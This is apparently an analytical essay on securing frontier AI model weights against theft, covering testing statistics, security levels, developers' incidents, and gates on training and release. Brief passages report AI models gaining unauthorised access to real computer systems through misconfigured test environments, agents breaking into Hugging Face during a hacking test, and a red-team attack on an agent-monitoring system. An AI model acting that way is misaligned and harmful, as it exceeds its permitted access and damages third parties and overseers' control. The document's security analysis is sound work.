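No developer will run 366 test campaigns, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources. A design review examines the plans for routes to the weights and for weaknesses that several layers share, which attack tests may miss for years. The review is most valuable before construction starts. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warns that developers could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the necessary security. But a design review can't detect a cable that a technician later leaves connected or an unknown flaw in a chip the developer bought.

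An audit checks that each required measure exists and works as described. The 3/n rule applies here too. If an auditor picks 60 of 1,000 permissions at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 5% of the 1,000, or 50, could still be improper. Software can check all 1,000, so auditors should sample only what they have to inspect by hand. Even a perfect audit confirms only that the developer has the measures on its list, and doesn't measure how often an attacker would get past them.

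Testing each layer separately takes far fewer attacks than testing the whole system. Testers are given a position inside the outer defences and attack the next layer from there. With three equally strong and independent layers, each must stop 80% of OC4 operations, and 14 attempts per layer, all failing, would show that it does. That makes 42 tests instead of 366. The saving depends entirely on the layers being independent. The developer's limit for flaws that defeat all three layers was 0.72% of OC4 operations, and confirming that directly would take about 417 tests of the whole system, so design reviewers have to make the case for independence.

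Incident records are the only evidence that involves real attackers, but they omit incidents the developer didn't notice. The developer can stage thefts to estimate what share its monitoring misses, though a few tests give only a rough estimate. If monitoring catches all ten of ten staged thefts, the developer can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of such thefts.

These kinds of evidence are much stronger together. Suppose the developer's SL5 defences either work as planned and let through 0.5% of OC4 operations, or contain a serious mistake and let through 10%. If the developer thinks the two are equally likely, it should estimate that 5.25% of operations would succeed. If twenty test attacks at the OC4 level all failed, the chance that the defences work as planned would rise from 50% to 88%, and the estimate would fall to 1.6%, still about twice the target.

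Now suppose a design review and an audit have already made the reviewers 90% confident. The same 20 failures raise their confidence to 98.5% and lower the estimate to 0.64%, which meets the target. If one of the 20 tests had succeeded, the estimate would have been 2.9%.

The estimate's weakness is that the 90% figure is the reviewers' judgement. If the true figure were 80%, the estimate after 20 failures would be 0.81%, which would barely pass. The developer should have people outside the company set this figure, and should publish the result as a judgement supported by tests, not as a measurement.

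### The levels that developers have reached

There is much less published evidence about real developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said that neither was fully at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

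Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because an assessor outside the company can't examine most of the controls that matter. But it doesn't show whether RAND underestimated or overestimated the company's security. Full access might have revealed protections that RAND didn't know about, or exceptions that weaken the protections it did know about.

The company's own documents settle part of the question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes the protections it calls ASL-3, which it applies to its more capable models. They aim to stop most attackers from stealing weights, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes three kinds of attacker from that aim:

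- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with novel attack methods or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws
- sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The August report kept the exclusions for state attackers and sophisticated insiders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers. It also expected the problem to get harder, because new computing sites add places to attack and models improve faster than defences. Measures against distillation also make theft relatively more attractive by closing off cheaper ways to copy a model.

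Anthropic therefore agrees with its critics that it cannot reliably stop a determined state. The remaining disagreement is about SL3. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access as well as criminal syndicates. ASL-3 excludes many of those insiders, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

That exclusion was also central to an earlier online dispute over whether Anthropic met its own standard. One critic estimated that hundreds of people had both the opportunity and the motive to obtain the weights. Some of them clearly worked outside Anthropic and had different interests, yet the company's definition counted them as sophisticated insiders. The critic sympathised with the difficulty but thought few readers of the policy would realise how much it left out. In Anthropic's defence, it states the exclusion openly and says that defending against these people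 would take more investment than it has yet made. The company may well comply on its own definition, but the standard doesn't cover some of the people best placed to steal a model.

The February report also lists ten controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to the weights, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts, and a rule that rejects operations from unapproved network locations. An auditor could check each control, but the list gives no success rates, so nobody can use it to tell whether one in ten OC4 operations would succeed or one in a hundred.

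The exclusions matter more as the models improve. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers an internal model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, and that this model's weights had only ASL-3 protection. A developer that tests only the security of its public products can fail to test the protection of the model most worth stealing.

### The record of thefts and near misses

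Several incidents at Anthropic suggest that developers don't reliably notice intrusions, although none involved stolen weights. That makes it less reassuring that RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks by 2024, and that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft as of December 2025.

In one incident, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or entered the core networks. The quick response is good evidence that Anthropic can handle an intrusion once it knows about it, but the weeks before the tip count against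 its ability to detect one.

In another case, the filters that block dangerous biology questions were off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught, so the record looked clean because nothing was being logged. A security team that uses alarm counts as evidence needs to check that the alarms were on.

Anthropic also missed what its own models were doing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment at another company left them connected to the internet. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the tests, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

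CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI using Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws and report them. The break-in suggests that a developer shouldn't assume only OC3 teams of ten can get past its outer layer. It doesn't show that three people could steal a model, because entering a company is only one step towards its weights.

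### How events should change the estimate

A theft should change the estimate much more than a year without one does. In the earlier simplified case, there was a 60% chance that the annual theft probability is 2% and a 40% chance that it is 10%, which averages to 5.2%. A year without theft lowers the average only to 5.0%, even if the developer would certainly have noticed a theft. A theft raises it to 8.2%. The developer can then lower the estimate to reflect its repairs, but it should first ask why its reviewers missed the vulnerability, since they may have missed others.

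Near misses are more common than thefts, so the developer can learn from them sooner. If three independent layers each let through 20% of OC4 operations, the share that pass two layers and fail at the third is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

With two OC4 operations a year, an intrusion should reach the last layer about once in 16 years. The chance of two in a single year is about one in 500. If that happened, the developer should conclude that attacks are more frequent or its layers weaker than it assumed, even though the last layer held both times. Many managers would instead conclude that the security was working.

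New attacker abilities can make the estimate out of date even if the developer has had no incident. In December 2026, US officials told the *New York Times* that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several government agencies with an AI tool called Artex. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, and that the tool automates attacks and lets hackers target many organisations at once.

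Such a tool could raise both the number of attacks and their success rate. If the invented developer's OC4 attackers became twice as likely to succeed at SL5, or attacked twice as often, its median annual theft probability would rise from 3.25% to 4.2%, above the ceiling. If both happened, the probability would be 6.1%. The suspicion alone justifies asking the people who made the estimate whether they still believe it, but not doubling either the attack frequency or the success rate.

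The attackers' choice of models is also worth watching. In the misuse cases covered by Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. If someone published the weights of a comparable model, attackers could use it without those safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to update their threat models as attack routes change and as more capable models shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

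Between its six-monthly updates, the invented developer also reviews its estimates after any of the following events.

| Event | What the developer re-estimates |
|---|---|
| An intruder or a tester gets past a layer | Success on that route, and the strength of similar layers |
| Someone outside the company discovers an intrusion first | The share of attacks that monitoring catches |
| Monitoring or logging fails | Everything inferred from quiet records during the failure |
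| The developer adds a site or supplier, or allows an exception to a rule | The list of routes to the weights |
| Thieves take another developer's weights, or a new attack tool appears | Attempt rates and success probabilities |
| Anyone releases a much more capable model | Attackers' abilities, and the value of the weights |

The board writes this list in advance, as it did its tolerance, so that managers can't dismiss an inconvenient incident as minor.

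### Checking defences that have to stay secret

Outsiders have good reason to want the evidence, but a full account of a developer's weaknesses would help thieves. Redaction is the usual compromise. The August report lists ten controls like those in February's. According to the commentary on it, the report withholds caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. Thieves learn little from this, but customers and legislators learn only that most of the controls have some limitation, which could be trivial or serious.

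A trusted reviewer can check claims against evidence that the public can't see. For its *Pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic gave all the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later report, says its reviewers saw five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. That review was about automated research, but the same procedure would suit a review of protections against weight theft.

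METR has also tested defences directly. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Outsiders can learn from this that a short test was enough to find real vulnerabilities, without learning where they were.

Reviews like these still depend on someone asking for them. Thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

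Governments can receive more information than the public. The full text of the data centre report that TIME covered circulated inside the White House, while everyone else got a redacted version. Mehta reports that Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and expert help. That would improve the estimate of how often states will try to steal a model, which tests can't measure.

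For the hypothetical developer, a reviewer with full access publishes the class of attacker; the number, length and budget of the tests; the estimated probability of success, with its range; the date; and the number of serious findings not yet fixed. The attack routes, products and locations stay secret. The developer also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full review, a short code that would no longer match if the text were changed. If a theft occurs later, investigators can use the fingerprint to confirm that the review they receive is the original.

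Publishing an estimate could help a thief choose the less secure of two developers. A developer could reduce that risk by stating only whether it met each target and by roughly what margin. If it kept even that secret, the people who would bear most of the loss from a theft would have to rely on the developer's assurance that its security is adequate.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This improves on only requiring developers to publish a framework. But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, one whose framework excludes nation-state attackers could pass every year.

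Annual audits are also slow for a model with a two-year life, since an audit six months in would come a quarter of the way through that life. The invented developer therefore commissions its main audit before the weights exist and repeats the relevant parts whenever an event on its list occurs.

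## Making training and release depend on the security achieved

An audit that finds the defences too weak helps only if the developer then has to stop something. A gate is a rule that forbids a step, such as training or release, until the developer has shown that its security meets the requirement. Outsiders notice release most, but thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before release.

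### Exposure before release

Suppose the invented developer, whose figures remain illustrative, needs six months to test its model after training. It keeps the weights at SL3 during the tests, then moves them to a new SL5 site and opens the service to customers. It has kept its promise never to release a model below SL5. But the chance of theft during the tests was:

1 − exp(−0.48 × 0.5) = 21.3%

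At SL5 it would have been:

1 − exp(−0.033 × 0.5) = 1.6%

Over the model's two-year life, the chance of theft is 25.1%, compared with 6.4% if the developer had trained and tested at SL5. About 83% of the expected thefts happen before release, so the release gate does not prevent them.

Holding the model back for longer doesn't help if it stays at SL3. After a year the chance of theft reaches 38.1%, even if the developer has no customers. A release gate is still useful against the separate risk of customers misusing the model.

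Some models never reach a release gate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a model that its staff use heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. The article does not mention theft as a reason for not releasing the model.

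### Where to put the gates

A developer can put a gate before each step that creates the weights or gives more people and machines access to them.

| Gate | What the developer must show first | What can happen without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training site meets the targets | Thieves take the model before anyone has tested it |
| Before internal use | Staff and AI agents can use the model without being able to copy it | Hundreds of people and programs become routes to the weights |
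| Before public access | The computers that serve customers meet the targets | Attackers break in through the public service |
| Before copies leave | The partner or second data centre meets the same targets | Attackers go to the least secure copy |

The last gate is easy to overlook because sharing a copy of the model doesn't weaken security at the developer's own site. If the hypothetical developer runs its model at SL5 but sends a copy to a partner at SL4, and attackers direct all their attempts at the partner, the annual theft probability rises from 3.25% to 13.5%.

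The training gate prevents the most exposure but is the hardest to apply, because the model can't be tested before it is trained. The developer has to forecast the model's abilities, for instance from smaller models trained the same way. It also has to protect checkpoints, the copies it saves during training, since a partly trained model may already be dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to assess a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. If the forecast is too low, the developer discovers the danger only after storing the weights for months on a system that isn't secure enough.

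### Four ways to handle a six-month gap

Suppose the invented developer could finish training today, but its SL5 site will not open for six months. Running the model would earn $1 billion a year, as before, and rivals will match it in two years whatever happens. Each month of delay therefore costs about $83 million in earnings that the developer can't recover later. It has four options:

- **Proceed:** train and test at SL3, then release at SL5 in six months.
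- **Wait:** finish training when SL5 opens, and release the model six months later than planned.
- **Use an isolated site:** train and test now in a small SL5 building with no outside connection. This costs an extra $0.4 billion and delays release by three months.
- **Train a less dangerous model:** leave out material on hacking and biology and otherwise proceed. A theft would do a quarter of the harm, but the model would earn 30% less.

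The table uses median estimates. It leaves out the price of the main SL5 site, which the developer pays in every case.

| Option | Theft within two years | Expected harm from theft | Cost of delay and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 25.1% | $5.03 billion | $0 | $5.03 billion |
| Wait | 4.8% | $0.97 billion | $0.50 billion | $1.47 billion |
| Isolated site | 6.4% | $1.28 billion | $0.65 billion | $1.93 billion |
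| Less dangerous model | 25.1% | $1.26 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.71 billion |

Proceeding is by far the worst choice for society. Waiting prevents about $4.1 billion of expected harm and costs the developer $0.5 billion, so the delay would have to cost about eight times as much before proceeding became the better choice. But a developer that counted only its own tenth of the harm would proceed, because waiting would save it only $0.41 billion. Managers who decide on the day, with the company's accounts in front of them, will tend to proceed too.

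The other three options are close enough in cost that their ranking depends on the assumptions. If the model earned more than about $2.8 billion a year, the isolated site would cost less than waiting. The table also omits what customers lose during a delay. If they gain a dollar for every dollar the developer earns, including their losses doubles the cost of lost service, but waiting is still cheapest.

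Training a less dangerous model raises the theft ceiling as well as lowering the expected harm. If every loss is a quarter of its former size, only 32.5% of thefts cost $2 billion or more, and the ceiling rises from 4% to 30.8%. The probability of theft in the first year is 22.6%, or about 28% using the mean, as the board does. Both are below the new ceiling, so the developer may train this model at SL3. This depends on the model staying less dangerous after a theft, but a thief with the weights might train the missing knowledge back in. The developer should test how much that would cost before relying on the higher ceiling.

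### How Anthropic's gate changed

The pause commitment in Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, could block training and release, but as GovAI recounts, it always had an exception. At first the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

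Anthropic also changed what the gate required. Until May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that these weapons risks would need large numbers of people to have unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. That reasoning is weaker where a single theft could cause a disaster. The standard also became easier to meet while keeping the name "ASL-3", which shows why a gate should specify the attackers and their permitted success rate.

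In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI reports another reason for the change besides the collective action problem. When reaching a threshold triggers expensive protections or a pause, a developer has an incentive not to declare that it has reached one. Any rule that depends on the developer's own assessment of its model creates the same incentive.

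The current version, 3.4, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two capability thresholds. The first is the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's. The second is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic currently assesses this second threshold only for AI research. The recommended level also depends on who is likely to attack; for example, developers and states that had joined a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats.

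Anthropic's plans are more modest. It promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at the weapons threshold and ambitious research projects on security at the research threshold, but sets no date for reaching SL4 in either case. Even a developer that followed the recommendation in full might exceed its risk tolerance, since the invented developer's theft probability at SL4 is more than three times its ceiling.

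Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has reached the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

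Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when commercial pressure is strongest. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may pause in any circumstances it chooses, which permits a pause in such a race but doesn't require one.

### Gates at other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the written commitments that such policies share. The policies differ in what triggers a security requirement, how strict it is, and what must stop if it isn't met.

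| Policy and trigger | Security required | What the gate stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | SL4 recommended; at least ASL-3 promised | No stated pause |
| Anthropic: automated research | SL4 recommended; security research promised | Development and release, but only in the two situations above |
| OpenAI, "High": the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | A list of practices during development, with no success rates | Release |
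| OpenAI, "Critical": the model creates a new kind of severe threat | A standard that OpenAI had not yet written in 2025 | Further development |

OpenAI's practices for High models include layered defences, strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and independent audits. Most large companies with valuable data could claim similar practices, so the list doesn't show which attackers the defences would stop. Before large-scale internal use of models that are highly capable at hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself.

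The gate for Critical models is stricter because it stops development, but only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. OpenAI can therefore resume development once it has written this standard, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is adequate.

The version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored uses RAND's security levels, which give outsiders more to check than a list of good practices would.

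### The Astra pause

OpenAI had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

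A separate incident, which did not involve Astra, added to the pressure. During a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

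OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the model had been released by 4 September.

Theft was at most a secondary reason for the pause. OpenAI's list of steps on 7 August included stronger protection and encryption of the weights, but *Path to Astra* names only malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as dangers that the safeguards had to address. The omission of theft is surprising because it would defeat most of the safeguards against malicious users. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's tests, but someone with the weights could retrain it to refuse none.

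The pause shows that a developer can stop training over security and resume within weeks. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified its standards, but the company let some Astra training continue under the new controls during the pause. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating and was setting the standards as it went.

The trigger came late for preventing theft, because OpenAI tightened its controls only after it had built and tested the model. Pausing work on a model also leaves its checkpoints in place, where they can still be stolen. At SL3, the invented developer would have a 1.8% chance of losing the weights during a two-week pause, the same as in any other two weeks. To reduce that risk, the developer would have to move the copies or protect them better.

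OpenAI has since moved towards an earlier gate. On the day OpenAI issued its August statement on pacing, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company planned to revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. If that documentation had to include evidence about theft, the rule would also make further training depend on weight security.

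### The dispute over marginal risk

Anthropic argues against pausing while others continue, on the grounds that less careful rivals would then set the pace. This implies that a developer should judge its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what others already create. Critics reply that every developer can use this argument to excuse the same risk.

The invented developer's choice between waiting and proceeding provides a test of both claims. Suppose one rival has an equally capable model and proceeds at SL3 for six months before reaching SL5. Suppose also that thieves attack each company at the usual rates, and that a second theft does no further harm. The chance that thieves get a model within two years is 44.0% if both companies proceed and 28.8% if the developer waits. Waiting still prevents $3.0 billion of expected harm and costs $0.5 billion, so one rival's decision to proceed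 is a weak reason for the developer to do the same.

The pause might still backfire if it helped the rival build a more dangerous model sooner. But it would have to make a theft from the rival more than 40% more harmful to outweigh the pause's benefit. That could happen if customers and staff left permanently for the rival, but a developer that relies on this argument should have to show why a six-month delay would have such a large effect.

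With nine rivals, the result changes.

| What the ten developers do | Chance that thieves get at least one model within two years |
|---|---|
| All proceed | 94.5% |
| Nine proceed and one waits | 93.0% |
| All wait | 39.0% |

A developer that waits alone lowers the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, which prevents $0.3 billion of expected harm at a cost of $0.5 billion. Each developer can therefore show that waiting alone isn't worthwhile. But if all ten waited, they would prevent $11.1 billion of expected harm at a total cost of $5 billion.

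Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Marginal risk is the correct measure for one company that cannot influence the others, but not for judging whether the industry's risk is acceptable, because ten small contributions can add up to near certainty. A regulator that required all ten companies to wait would prevent more than twice as much harm as the delay would cause. Without such a regulator, conditional promises like Anthropic's are better than nothing, but they work only if competitors can verify one another's security.

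Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, consider the collective action problem real and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic gave something up, because a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act. The table leaves out that benefit because it assumes that the other nine ignore what the first one does.

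OpenAI's framework sets conditions on the marginal-risk argument. The company may lower its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must also find that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The public announcement is valuable, but the other conditions are weaker than they look. All ten developers in the example could call 1.5 points insignificant, and nine of them could keep their safeguards just above those of the least protective developer.

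### When free models catch up

The marginal argument is more convincing when anyone can already download the weights of a model with the dangerous ability than when a rival's poorly protected model might be stolen. If the weights are already public, theft of a similar model adds little risk.

Suppose free models catch up, so that the average harm from stealing the invented developer's model falls in a straight line from $20 billion on the first day to zero after two years. Proceeding then causes $4.0 billion of expected harm instead of $5.0 billion, and waiting causes $0.4 billion instead of $1.0 billion. Waiting still prevents $3.6 billion of expected harm, at a cost of $0.5 billion. About 93% of the expected harm from proceeding comes from the first six months, because the developer's security is weakest when its model is furthest ahead. Catch-up by free models is therefore a reason to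 put the gate before training and relax it later.

Waiting would not be worthwhile if a free model were nearly as capable as the planned model before training began, because a theft would then add little harm. Waiting reduces the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points, so it stops being worthwhile once a theft would add less than about $2.5 billion of harm. A developer that relies on this argument should test the free model itself on the dangerous tasks. It should also count only models that are already available, because a theft today can do harm even if someone is expected to release an equal model next year.

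### What makes a gate hold

A gate needs a date by which the developer must produce the evidence. If a company promises only to reach SL4 "when feasible", it has no deadline to miss. With a fixed date, even small failures are visible. For example, Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it once finished a round of model evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval.

One named person must also be responsible for stopping the work if the evidence of security falls short. That person needs control over something practical, such as the computing time for the training run, and should not lose a bonus if the model is late.

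The default matters most when evidence is missing or unclear. OpenAI set a strict default for Astra by acting when it could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. Similarly, under its new monitoring, staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Evidence about security and about a model's abilities needs the same treatment. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. If missing evidence counts as a pass, a developer's gates will become easier to get through as its models become too capable for the tests to measure.

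The invented developer's board adopts this rule, with an illustrative date:

"No training run that we expect to produce a model in this class may start until an outside reviewer confirms that the site meets all our targets for limiting attack success. The reviewer reports by 1 March. If the report is late or inconclusive, the run does not start. The chief security officer controls the run's access to computers and must withhold it until the reviewer gives that confirmation."

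The board may still grant exceptions, but the company must publish each one with the reason, the added risk and an expiry date. Suppose managers ask to start training at SL4 one month before the SL5 site opens. That month carries a 1.2% chance of theft, which is about 30% of the risk the developer can tolerate in a year, so four such exceptions would exceed the annual limit. Stating the risk this way makes it hard to describe the exception as a technicality.

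The rule also has to cover security that gets worse after training. If an audit finds that the site no longer meets its targets, the developer must move the weights to a site that does, put them in locked offline storage, or delete them, because stopping the service would leave them just as exposed. Deleting the model would mean paying to train it again, so the board decides in advance how long the weights may stay on a failing site before the chief security officer has to remove them.
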